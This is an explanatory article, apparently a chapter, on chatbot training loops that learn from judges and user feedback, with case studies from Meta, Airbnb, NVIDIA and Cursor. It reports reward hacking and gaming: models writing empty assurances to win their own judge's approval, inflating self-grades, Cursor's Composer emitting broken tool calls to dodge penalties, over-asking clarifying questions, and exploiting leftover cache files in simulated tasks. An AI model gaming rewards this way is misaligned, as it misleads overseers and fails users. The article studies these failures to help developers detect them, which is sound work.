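The first term covers pairs in which both responses are flattering, and the second covers mixed pairs. With *p* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, this gives 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.232. In the next round, the chatbot starts from 23.2% instead of 20%.

| After round | Preference of 60% | Preference of 55% |
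|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 22% |
| 2 | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% | 25% |
| 8 | 54% | 35% |

After eight rounds, most of the responses are flattering, even though the judge's preference never changed. The result could be worse if the judge changed with the chatbot, because its preference for flattery might grow stronger as flattery became normal.

In the second column, a second judge with no such preference decides half of the pairs. The effective preference falls to 55%, and the style spreads about half as fast. A second judge with the same preference as the first would change nothing. Developers who use several judges therefore need ones that make different mistakes.

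Checking how often the judge agrees with people could easily miss this. In the first round, 32% of the pairs are mixed, and the judge's bias changes its choice in about a tenth of those, or 3% of all pairs. Because people consider these responses equal, neither choice counts as an error.

A more direct test is to have the model score pairs that people have rated as equal but that differ in the suspect style. About 200 such pairs would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% preference from none. Developers can also count how often the style appears in each version of the chatbot, since a rise from 20% to 31% in three releases would be easy to notice. Both tests only work for a style that somebody has already thought to check, which is one reason to have people score a sample of ordinary conversations too.

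In real loops, unlike in this example, responses seldom differ only in style, and a style spreads more slowly if the judge gives substance much more weight. Training may also exaggerate a preference instead of reproducing the mix of styles in the winning responses, particularly with DPO, which also trains on the losing responses.

### Self-rewarding language models

In 2019, Jason Weston and other researchers found that the self-feeding chatbot got worse when it trained on its own replies. Weston later co-wrote *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which a far larger model, Llama 2 70B, scored its own replies.

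The researchers first fine-tuned the model to write responses and to judge them, using 3,200 responses written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the judgements, but the researchers kept only those that ranked responses in the same order as people had.

In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the chatbot wrote four responses to each and scored them with the five-point prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair, unless their scores were the same. The researchers trained the chatbot on 3,964 of these pairs with DPO. The updated chatbot then wrote and scored responses for another round, which produced 6,942 pairs.

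Before any self-scoring, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its win rate rose to 15.4% after one round of self-scoring and 20.4% after two. In this experiment, the model's own scores also agreed more closely with human rankings after self-scoring.

The researchers found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. They concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. This is to be expected when the judge can check an answer only by its own reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge each step of a solution, since a single step is easier to check than a whole solution.

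The loop also relied on outside models, despite its name. The researchers used Claude 2 during training to compare saved versions of the model and decide when to stop, and they used GPT-4 to measure progress. If GPT-4 and Llama both give higher scores to the same style, some of the measured gain may come from style.

Later work suggests that the gains level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* ran the self-rewarding method on Llama 3 8B, a smaller but newer model, for four rounds. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 34.9% over the first three rounds, about four points per round, but reached only 35.5% in the fourth. One possible reason is that as the responses improve, their scores bunch together near the top of the scale, making it hard to tell which response is better. In the paper's own method, the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the results, so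 that its judging keeps improving.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a more optimistic explanation of why these models keep improving instead of degenerating. It proves that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The quantity that shrinks in the proof reflects how consistent the model is with itself and how stable its training is. This guarantee seems weaker than it sounds, because a model can become very consistent in making the same mistake.

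The starting model mattered a great deal in an experiment with much simpler tasks. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained small models to find routes through a one-room grid, then had them learn from their own answers to cross grids of up to 13 rooms. Models that labelled the larger grids themselves and trained on those labels improved little or not at all. Models did better when they solved smaller parts of a grid and a program joined the routes together.

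Even then, small differences in starting accuracy had large effects. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on the larger grids after 12 rounds, while one that solved 79.9% reached only 19.4%. A route is correct only if the part in every room is correct. If errors in different rooms are independent, the better model gets a five-room route right 97% of the time and the weaker one 33%, so the weaker model trains mostly on wrong answers.

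Shin and colleagues also tried removing bad labels. In long addition, they built each label by adding blocks of digits separately and joining the results, which gives a wrong answer when one block carries a digit into the next. The model kept improving when they filtered out these cases, but without the filter its accuracy rose at first and then fell. In a third task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, filtering left no correct examples of certain long runs, and accuracy on those fell towards zero while overall accuracy looked good. A chatbot team that discards every conversation its judge flags as doubtful could similarly leave its model with no good examples of some kinds of conversation.

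These tasks have right answers, which most conversations lack, and the models were tiny. But the results show that a loop can keep improving a model for many rounds when most of the labels are right, and that whether they are right depends largely on the starting model's accuracy.

### Learning to please the judge

The judge's errors described so far are biases that a chatbot picks up by accident. Reinforcement learning can also uncover weaknesses in the judge that no ordinary response would expose.

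Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on school mathematics without telling it the answers. After each solution, the same model answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was

*r* = log P("Yes" | problem, solution).

The reward is −0.69 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, and −0.11 if it gives 0.9. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers used the true answers for the reward. This result fits the old idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

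With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write solutions that it would score as correct, even when they were wrong. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer over and over.

Freezing the judge didn't solve the problem. It made little difference to accuracy in the shorter runs, and with two other frozen models as judges, accuracy peaked and then declined. The chatbot can still learn a frozen judge's weaknesses, even though the judge itself can't drift.

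Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and frozen versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. Because each reward is a logarithm, one very low probability can outweigh several high ones. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average reward is −1.23, lower than if all four gave it 0.5. The reward rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. The panel in the flattery example would fail in the same way if its members had the same preferences.

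Giving the judge some true answers helped. When the researchers included the true answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1% it declined slightly. They think the known answers anchor the judge's idea of what is correct. The logarithm may also play a part. A solution that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 raises its logarithm by 0.04, so 99 such gains add up to about 4. A single wrong solution that the judge rejects, with a probability of 0.001 for "Yes", lowers the total by nearly 7.

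A support chatbot's developers could do something similar with questions about prices, opening hours or account balances, where a program can look up the answer. Empty assurances would then be a less reliable way to score well, though the lookup would not show whether the chatbot's tone was right.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a similar problem and remedy for a model trained to predict what a computer environment would return after an AI agent's action. The developers found that the model could raise an LLM judge's score by praising its own prediction, without predicting any better. They now base part of the reward on fixed rules that check whether the prediction is right, and they separate the prediction from any other text before scoring it, so the praise doesn't affect the score.

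Scores and quality can diverge even when the model's weights don't change. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which one model repeatedly revised a text in response to another model's evaluations. The evaluator's score could keep rising while the text got worse. A chatbot that drafts, scores and rewrites each response before showing it to the user could have this problem from its first day of deployment.

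The shortcut is even easier if the model's own grade is the reward and training adjusts how it grades. Rentschler and Roberts trained only the solutions, so the model had to find solutions that won a yes. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had models write a response and grade it between 0 and 1, then trained them on both the response and the grade. Giving every response a 1 always earns the maximum reward, however bad the responses are. A model that grades honestly earns the average quality of its responses, *r*, so inflating the grades gains an average of 1 − *r* per response.

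Africa and Ting compared three versions of the training to find out whether the incentive or mere overconfidence was responsible. In one, the grade the model gave itself was its reward. In another, the model graded itself but a separate measure of quality set the reward. In the third, a control, the model did not grade itself. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on simple arithmetic, film reviews and one-sentence news summaries.

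Grades were most inflated for summaries, where quality is hardest to judge. When Llama was rewarded with the grade it gave itself, its reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its summaries, measured by how much their wording overlapped with reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. In the control version, quality was about 0.20. On film reviews, where each answer is plainly right or wrong, grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral learned to answer 75% of arithmetic problems correctly but also to inflate its grades.

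For summaries, taking the grade out of the reward reduced the gap between grades and measured quality from about 0.92 to 0.55. The grades no longer affected the reward, so the reward can't explain the remaining gap. Part of it may come from the quality measure, which is harsh because a good summary can use different words from the reference. But the gap disappeared on film reviews and arithmetic, so the models' grades were least trustworthy on the kind of open-ended writing that fills most chatbot conversations.

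## What have these loops achieved in live products?

Four companies have published detailed accounts of scoring loops in live products. In all four, most judgements come from people, whether paid staff or the product's users, and few come from the chatbot itself.

| Company | Product | Who judges the responses | What the scores change | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Characters to chat with | Paid annotators, with some use of users' reactions | The chatbot's weights | Seven-day A/B tests |
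| Airbnb | Suggested replies for support staff | The staff who use them | Models that search, rank and write | Held-out cases and staff comparisons |
| NVIDIA | Answers to employees' questions | Employees, with thumbs ratings | Models that route and rewrite questions | Held-out and synthetic questions |
| Cursor | Coding assistant | Programmers, through their behaviour | The assistant's weights | A/B test |

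### Meta's social chatbot

Meta's chatbot plays characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mainly for entertainment and company. Meta's aim was to increase engagement, meaning how much people use it. *CharacterFlywheel* measures this in two ways. Engagement breadth is roughly the average share of days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is roughly the average number of messages from users who were active at all. (The paper's definitions are more general, but its appendix gives daily participation and messages sent as examples.)

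Each round starts with conversations from the current version. Meta removes private and unsafe material and selects a varied sample in which no character accounts for more than 3% of the conversations. Annotators choose the more engaging of two responses, and Meta trains a reward model on their choices. Meta uses the reward model first to pick the best responses for fine-tuning and later to provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. Between these steps, it uses a little DPO to fix urgent problems with safety and style. The best candidate then goes into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

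The reward model goes out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 judged 72.5% of the comparisons correctly in the newest batch it had trained on, but only 56–58% in the batches from the next three months, where guessing would score 50%. Adding each new batch to the training data brought accuracy on that batch back to 72–74%.

Old conversations also become less useful for training. In one A/B test, Meta compared two models that differed only in the conversations used for reinforcement learning. The model trained on conversations from the latest version had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the one trained on conversations from earlier versions. This is good evidence for repeating the loop instead of collecting one large dataset and reusing it.

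Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024. The table shows the eight that followed, with approximate 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns show how often Meta's reward model rated the new version's responses above the old version's, first on users' conversations and then on internal testers'.

| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
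|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | 3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 8.8 ± 2.4 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

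Meta reports that seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. One of those seven, version 8, had slightly lower breadth than its predecessor, though the difference could be due to chance. The other six had positive results on both measures, but only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly improved both.

Some of the gains also came from new features. Version 9 let users ask for images, and Meta credits this with all of the version's 1.7% gain in breadth. Version 10 began adding images without being asked, and Meta calls this the main reason for its gain in breadth. Versions 11, 13 and 14 are therefore better evidence of the loop's own effect.

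If every change lasted, the eight results compounded would raise breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. These estimates are probably too high, because a seven-day test can't distinguish a lasting improvement from curiosity about something new. Meta's chart shows total engagement rising over the period, but the company says model updates don't explain all of the growth.

### What happened with version 12

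Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' conversations, 70.7%, but the worst result with actual users. Depth fell by 2.9% and breadth didn't change. This is over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues had produced in the laboratory.

Depth can fall even when nobody sends fewer messages, because the measure leaves out inactive users. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages each, and a new version attracts five more who send four each. The average falls from 20 to about 18.5. But version 12 hardly changed breadth, so an influx of light users probably doesn't explain its fall in depth.

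On internal testers' conversations, however, the reward model had given version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%. Meta concluded that training had overfitted the chatbot to the user conversations used to train the reward model. It now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning sign, and it has capped the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

The evidence for that exact ceiling is weak. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on users' conversations, at 66.5% and 68.1%, yet were among the most successful releases. Meta writes that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 did so only under a second reward model, which compares two responses directly and gave it 64.0%. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. However, one clear failure is not enough to show how large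 a gap is dangerous.

### Why Meta didn't train directly on users' reactions

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a response, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or giving it a thumbs-up. In a small study, predictions of these two reactions ranked the chatbot's versions much as the annotators' reward model did. But Meta found four biases that made the predictions unsafe as a direct reward for reinforcement learning:

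- Users often don't react when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and save their thumbs-up for the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured wordy answers over useful questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Training on them rewards sycophancy, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the response.
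- The predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest response.

Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up as extra scores for rejection sampling. This is more cautious than using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot can keep moving towards whatever the predictor overrates.

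Correcting the reward isn't always enough. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the text given to its reward model, so that the model couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. Meta attributes this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in a conversation, which contained emojis. A chatbot that learns from its own past conversations can therefore exaggerate a habit even when the scores don't reward it. Meta now cleans up the conversations as well as the reward.

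### Engagement is not helpfulness

Meta's A/B tests show that people used the chatbot more, but not that they got what they needed or were glad afterwards that they had spent the time. People may send more messages because they enjoy the conversation or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them.

*CharacterFlywheel* also reports measurements more directly related to helpfulness, with mixed results. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions, as judged by an LLM, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. That matters to users who design a character and want it to stay in role. But version 7 scored lower than Meta's general-purpose model of the same size on hard mathematics problems (50.5% against 68.0%) and short programming tasks (66.6% against 86.0%). This may have been a sensible trade-off for the product, since few people ask fictional characters to write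 code, but it would be a poor one for an assistant.

One fix clearly made the chatbot more useful. The chatbot had been answering in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model made this worse by scoring English responses higher. Meta collected new preference pairs and training examples from these failures. On a deliberately difficult test set, the share of responses in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

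### Airbnb's support staff

Airbnb's loop aims at helpfulness more directly. The chatbot drafts replies to customers, and the support staff who score the drafts also decide whether to send them. In the pilot that Zhao and colleagues describe, 40 staff scored more than 5,000 cases. For each, they saw two suggested replies in random order and said which was better and by how much. They also recorded whether they would use it and why, which of its source documents were relevant, and what information was missing.

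Each person scored about 11 cases a day. The median times for the four steps add up to about six minutes a case, so the work took roughly an hour a day, though some cases took much longer. The company reports that these staff were still about as productive as colleagues who weren't scoring.

The labels were more reliable than those from Airbnb's previous method, in which annotators worked through old and simulated cases in spreadsheets. Reviewers checked the labels against what staff had told the customer. A label was wrong if, for example, someone marked a cancellation policy as irrelevant and then used it to advise the customer. Labels for document relevance passed this check 92.3% of the time, up from 43.6% with the previous method, and preferences between replies passed 83.2%, up from 63.5%.

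The next table compares the system before retraining with versions trained on the two kinds of labels.

| Measure | Before | Labels from old method | Labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the top 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correct citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
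| Correct responses | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Helpfulness rose by 0.055 in total, or 8.4%. The old kind of label accounts for 0.033 of this, so collecting labels during live work added 0.022. That 0.022 may overstate the new method's benefit, because the test cases also came from the live labels and Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the two training sets were the same size. The clearest advantage of the live loop may be speed, since it cut update time from three months to weeks.

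The helpfulness score is an estimate that combines a reward model trained on earlier preferences with GPT-4's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each of the two agrees with Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time. Human comparisons also support the result, with staff preferring the retrained system's reply in 60% of cases and the old system's in 33%.

They also used its suggestions more often, with the adoption rate rising by 4.5%, though the paper doesn't give the starting rate or say whether the change is relative. The rise is modest compared with their clear preference, perhaps because a reply can be better than the alternative without being good enough to send. The pilot didn't measure customer satisfaction or how quickly problems were solved, both of which Zhao and colleagues list as measures for future work.

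### What the filter and the staff's decisions added

At Airbnb, having a language model discard doubtful labels helped the system find and cite the right documents, but it didn't noticeably improve the writing. Airbnb trained the system on the same batches with and without this filter. The filter raised the share of relevant documents found from 0.670 to 0.708 and the citation score from 0.112 to 0.131. Helpfulness rose only from 0.696 to 0.703, which the researchers regard as no real change, and correctness stayed at 0.880.

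In a separate experiment, Airbnb found that training could make the chatbot's replies more helpful but its citations worse. Airbnb scores citations by the overlap between the documents the chatbot cites and those a person cites. If the chatbot cites A and B and the person cites A, C and D, they share one document out of four, so the score is 0.25. Training only on replies that staff had called "better" or "significantly better" raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb also required that staff had adopted the preferred reply, both scores rose from their starting values, helpfulness to 0.718 and citations to 0.137.

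Preferences alone apparently rewarded replies that read well but had weaker support. Staff may have paid more attention to whether a reply was right when they had to send it to a customer. Developers of other chatbots could combine ratings of how good a response seems with a similar signal, such as whether a person acts on the response.

In a test on about 2,000 cases, staff judged replies as reliably after the conversation with the customer as during it, except when identifying missing information. Labels of what was missing passed review 76.5% of the time when staff recorded them immediately and 63.9% when they did so later. Zhao and colleagues suggest that busy live-chat teams record missing information immediately and leave everything else until after the conversation.

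Training on the same labels helped a small model far more than a large one. It raised the helpfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.379 to 0.606, but raised that of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B only from 0.632 to 0.644. The larger model still scored higher. A company with a weak model can therefore expect bigger gains from a loop like this than a company with a strong one, but switching to a stronger model might help just as much.

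### NVIDIA's second repair

Besides the router, NVIDIA's loop repaired the component that rewrites an employee's question before the system searches its documents. When someone asked about the "RESS planning team", this component interpreted RESS as "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate and Site Services", so the search failed and the chatbot found no answer.

Shukla and colleagues read 250 of the 495 complaints by hand and found ten errors of this kind. They chose four as patterns and had a very large Llama model write 5,000 synthetic examples from them. They then fine-tuned a small model on 80% of these examples. On the examples kept for testing, the small model rewrote 77.5% of questions correctly. The model it was meant to replace, almost nine times its size, rewrote 73.8% correctly. The small model was also faster, taking 1.1 seconds instead of 1.9.

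The gain in accuracy may not mean much. The training and test examples all come from the same four mistakes, and only the small model was trained on examples of them. With about 500 test questions, a difference of 3.7 points could also be partly due to chance. The gain in speed is more certain. The two repairs together cut about one second from a response that used to take about 12.

NVIDIA reports no A/B test and no count of complaints after the repairs. An LLM judge gave the assistant's answers 4.2 out of 5 for correctness before the repairs, but the paper doesn't give a later score. Most complaints had other causes, which the team couldn't investigate as fully as it wanted, partly because company policy restricted the storage of complete questions and answers. This case is good evidence that a few complaints can lead engineers to a specific fault, but it provides little evidence about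 whether employees got better answers.

### Cursor's coding assistant

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding assistant. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and Composer reads files, edits them, runs commands and replies. (SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported.)

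Cursor had already trained its Tab model on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar loop for Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights. Cursor then runs automated tests on the new version, including one built from its own programming work, and releases it if nothing important has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so a new version can appear several times a day, whereas Meta's versions were three to six weeks apart.

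Running the loop quickly keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Even then, users' reactions are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of sessions. Older data would make training harder and over-optimisation more likely.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. If these are relative changes, the first is small, at about 31 fewer messages for every 1,000 dissatisfied ones. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates, the number of users or any margin of error.

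The measures are also close to what the model seems to have been trained on. Part of the reward depends on Composer's edits, and Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with a response. A rise in these measures therefore partly shows that the training did what it was designed to do. Still, an edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence that the model helped than a longer conversation is, because the programmer has a reason to remove code that doesn't work.

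### Two ways Composer cheated

Composer learned to earn better rewards in two ways that its developers hadn't intended. The first involved tool calls, the formatted instructions that a model writes in order to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a genuine attempt would probably earn a negative reward, while a broken call removed the example from training. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures.

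Any rule for discarding data can have this effect if the model's own behaviour determines which data developers discard. Airbnb's filter is less exposed to this problem because Airbnb trains on a fixed set of examples rather than on new ones the model produces as it learns.

Composer's second trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. It learned to do this because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. The model then does better by asking whenever an edit has less than an even chance of success, however clear the request is. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too much. The share of responses with edits was falling steeply, and would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through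 its monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor's reward for Tab has the same structure, since showing no suggestion earns 0, but there it worked as intended. A programmer who is typing loses little when Tab shows nothing, whereas an unnecessary question from Composer delays someone who has asked for a change.

Meta and Cursor had opposite problems with clarifying questions. Meta's predictor of thumbs-ups undervalued them because users wait for the final answer before reacting, while Cursor's reward let the model avoid penalties by asking them. In both cases, the score for a single response didn't account for the question's purpose, which was to improve a later response.

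Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. This is only partly convincing. Raising the reward does improve the model if the reward captures what users want, as the argument assumes. But both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward didn't capture that, and Cursor found the second by tracking how often the model edited code, not from users' complaints.

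### How much of Composer's progress came from users

Most of Composer's ability comes from training outside the live loop. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took an existing open model, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming sessions. On Cursor's own test of realistic programming tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The live loop's results show no sign of a gain that large.

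In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing for the model, explained why learning from real users is harder than learning in a simulation. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or even 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows which were better than usual for that task. A real user provides only one attempt, so a bad result could mean that the response was poor or just that the task was hard. Mistakes also waste real users' time, and people stop using a bad model, which leaves nothing to learn from. Dzhulgakov called the live loop the cherry on top, and it can only improve a model that is already good.

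Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's gains to more training, harder simulated tasks and new methods, one of which uses written feedback. A single reward for a session with hundreds of tool calls would barely reflect one bad call. So when Composer makes a specific mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point and trains the model towards what it would have written with the hint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses almost the same method, with a user's complaint instead of the hint.

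Simulated tasks gave Composer new ways to cheat. In some of them, Cursor deletes a feature from a program and asks Composer to rebuild it. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the deleted code. In another, it reconstructed a piece of third-party software from its compiled form. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both cases.

Live feedback may become more useful as assistants take on longer tasks. Users will respond less often, perhaps once every few hours, but they will be judging finished work rather than single edits. Cursor expects this feedback to be clearer and is adapting its loop to learn from it.

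### How much is left to people

Airbnb relies the most on people. Its staff judge each case in the loop, and a person still decides what the customer receives, so a bad update inconveniences the company before it can harm anyone outside. At NVIDIA, employees only press a button to give feedback, but engineers and subject experts must work out what went wrong and how to fix it.

Meta pays people to compare responses and rewrite poor ones, and it changes the questions it asks them as new faults appear. Before a release, the chatbot has to pass automated tests and a review by people who try to make it misbehave. At Cursor, nobody deliberately rates responses for the loop. Software converts behaviour into rewards and runs the tests, while engineers design the rewards and watch for signs that the model is exploiting them. A new version comes out every five hours, so the engineers have little time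 to read its responses before users do. Cursor can work this way partly because programming leaves clear evidence, such as whether an edit survives. Advice about a refund or a medical symptom often produces no such evidence, or produces it weeks later.

Each of these accounts comes from the company that built the product, and outsiders can't rerun the tests. The companies also chose what to publish. Cursor's post gives three measures from its A/B test, all favourable. NVIDIA's paper recommends NVIDIA's own software for building such loops. Meta was more open. It published a failed version and the margins of error, so readers can check its claims against its data, though the two don't always match. The text of *CharacterFlywheel* says false refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, but its version-by-version results show a fall from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version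 15.

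## Do fewer exchanges per task show that a chatbot has improved?

Fewer exchanges show that a chatbot has improved only if it resolves at least as many tasks of the same kind. Developers like this measure because software can count the exchanges in every conversation, without annotators or an LLM judge. But a conversation may be short because the first response solved the problem or because it made the user give up, and the count can be the same in both cases.

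A task counts as resolved if it passes a test that the developers set in advance. For a refund request, the test might be whether the company sent the money.

### What developers can count

Each of the usual measures of efficiency can improve for a bad reason.

| Measure | What it covers | How it can improve while the chatbot gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per conversation | All exchanges divided by all conversations | Users give up sooner |
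| Exchanges per resolved task | All exchanges, including those on failed tasks, divided by resolved tasks | The chatbot gives up on hard tasks at once |
| Time per task | Minutes from the first message to the end | The chatbot answers faster but less carefully |
| Words read and written | Everything the user has to read and type | Responses leave out details the user needs |
| Repeat contacts | Users who come back with the same problem | Users phone the company or switch to a competitor |
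| Handovers to staff | Conversations that the chatbot passes to a person | The chatbot makes it harder to reach a person |

The number of exchanges also depends on where one conversation ends and the next begins. If a user gives up after five exchanges, opens a new chat and spends five more on the same problem, the log contains two conversations of five exchanges instead of one of ten. Developers can correct for this by linking a user's conversations about the same problem within, say, a week.

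Customer-service teams often track containment, the share of conversations that never reach a member of staff. Manning's *Planning for improvement*, a chapter from a guide for chatbot developers, separates containment from success. A user who leaves in frustration counts as contained, even though the task has failed. A planned transfer, such as sending a complicated claim to a specialist, is a success but isn't contained. The guide also groups users who immediately leave or ask for a person separately, because they never really tried the chatbot.

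### Shorter conversations, fewer solved problems

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 tasks each. Version A resolves 700 tasks in 6 exchanges each, and the other 300 fail after 8. Version B resolves 400 in 5 exchanges each, and the other 600 fail after 4.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 700 | 400 |
| Exchanges on resolved tasks | 700 × 6 = 4,200 | 400 × 5 = 2,000 |
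| Exchanges on failed tasks | 300 × 8 = 2,400 | 600 × 4 = 2,400 |
| Exchanges per task | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Exchanges per resolved task | 9.4 | 11.0 |

The average length falls by a third, from 6.6 exchanges to 4.4, although B fails twice as often. B also looks better on resolved tasks alone, averaging 5 exchanges instead of 6, but it may be resolving only the easy ones, which never needed many exchanges. Dividing all the exchanges by the number of resolved tasks reveals the problem, since each success now takes 11.0 exchanges instead of 9.4.

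Even the number of exchanges per resolved task can mislead. A hypothetical Version C could resolve the same 400 tasks as B but stop after one exchange on each of the other 600. It would use 2,600 exchanges in total, or 6.5 per resolved task, and so look much more efficient than A. Versions should therefore be compared first on the share of tasks they resolve, and exchange counts are useful mainly when those shares are about the same.

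The company may also care about how much work failed tasks create for its staff. B saves 2,200 exchanges but produces 300 more failures. If staff spend ten minutes on each failed task, B adds 50 hours of work.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Its test has 2,620 problems, each beginning with a vague request, such as asking when "a big game" will take place. The model has to find out which sport and team the user means, look up the answer with online tools, and then handle two follow-up requests. A language model plays the user. An LLM judge decides whether the model met each request and separately scores the conversation on five qualities, including efficiency, meaning how sparingly the model used tools and exchanges.

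Of the nine models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest efficiency score (0.70) and made the fewest tool calls (3.6 per conversation), but it had the second-lowest success rate, meeting 56.3% of requests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 for efficiency but met 69.6% of requests. In one conversation, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 out of 1 for overall quality but failed all three requests. Across the nine models, the rankings by overall quality and by success were only weakly correlated (0.23).

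### Rules for a fair comparison

Developers need to fix the success test before they see any results, because otherwise they can choose a test that the new version happens to pass. The test also shouldn't count a conversation as resolved just because the user didn't complain. If the 600 users whom Version B failed left without complaining, such a test would give B a perfect score.

Abandoned tasks should count in both the success rate and the number of exchanges per task. Otherwise, a chatbot scores better when it drives away the users with the hardest problems.

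The mix of tasks has to stay the same too. Suppose a simple question takes 3 exchanges and a hard one takes 10. If simple questions rise from half of all tasks to 70%, the average falls from 6.5 exchanges to 5.1 without any change in the chatbot. The mix could easily shift this way when a company launches a product that prompts many simple questions, or when it moves its hardest cases to staff.

An A/B test deals with this problem by giving both versions a similar mix. Developers should randomly assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a version. Otherwise, a user whose problem Version B doesn't solve on Monday may get Version A on Tuesday, and the extra conversation will count against A. The test also has to run long enough for users with unsolved problems to come back.

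### PARADISE: weighing success against cost

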